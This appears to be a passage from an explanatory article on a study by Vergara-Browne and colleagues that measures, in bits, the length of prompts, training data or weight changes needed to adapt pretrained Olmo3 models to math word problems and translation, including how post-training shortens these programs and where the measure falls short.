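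The length includes the script and its data, but not the model or the standard software libraries. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved 2.6% to 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, reached 78.4%, and much longer ones brought no substantial improvement. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which is based on overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

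Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length programs, and additional weights for the longest. Storing a change in the weights directly can take far more bits than storing the training data. Even at one bit per parameter, the change to a model with 3 billion parameters takes 3 billion bits, while the whole compressed GSM8K training set takes about 30 million.

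Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, greatly shortens the programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on a test of following instructions. After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores. The post-training data included the training sets for both tasks, so part of the effect may come from information moving from the programs into the weights.

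All these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The information the model contains about the task remains unknown, because calculating it also requires the length of the shortest program that performs the task without any pretrained model. The measure also ignores running time, so two 4,000-bit programs count the same even if one only supplies a prompt and the other trains the model before it answers.
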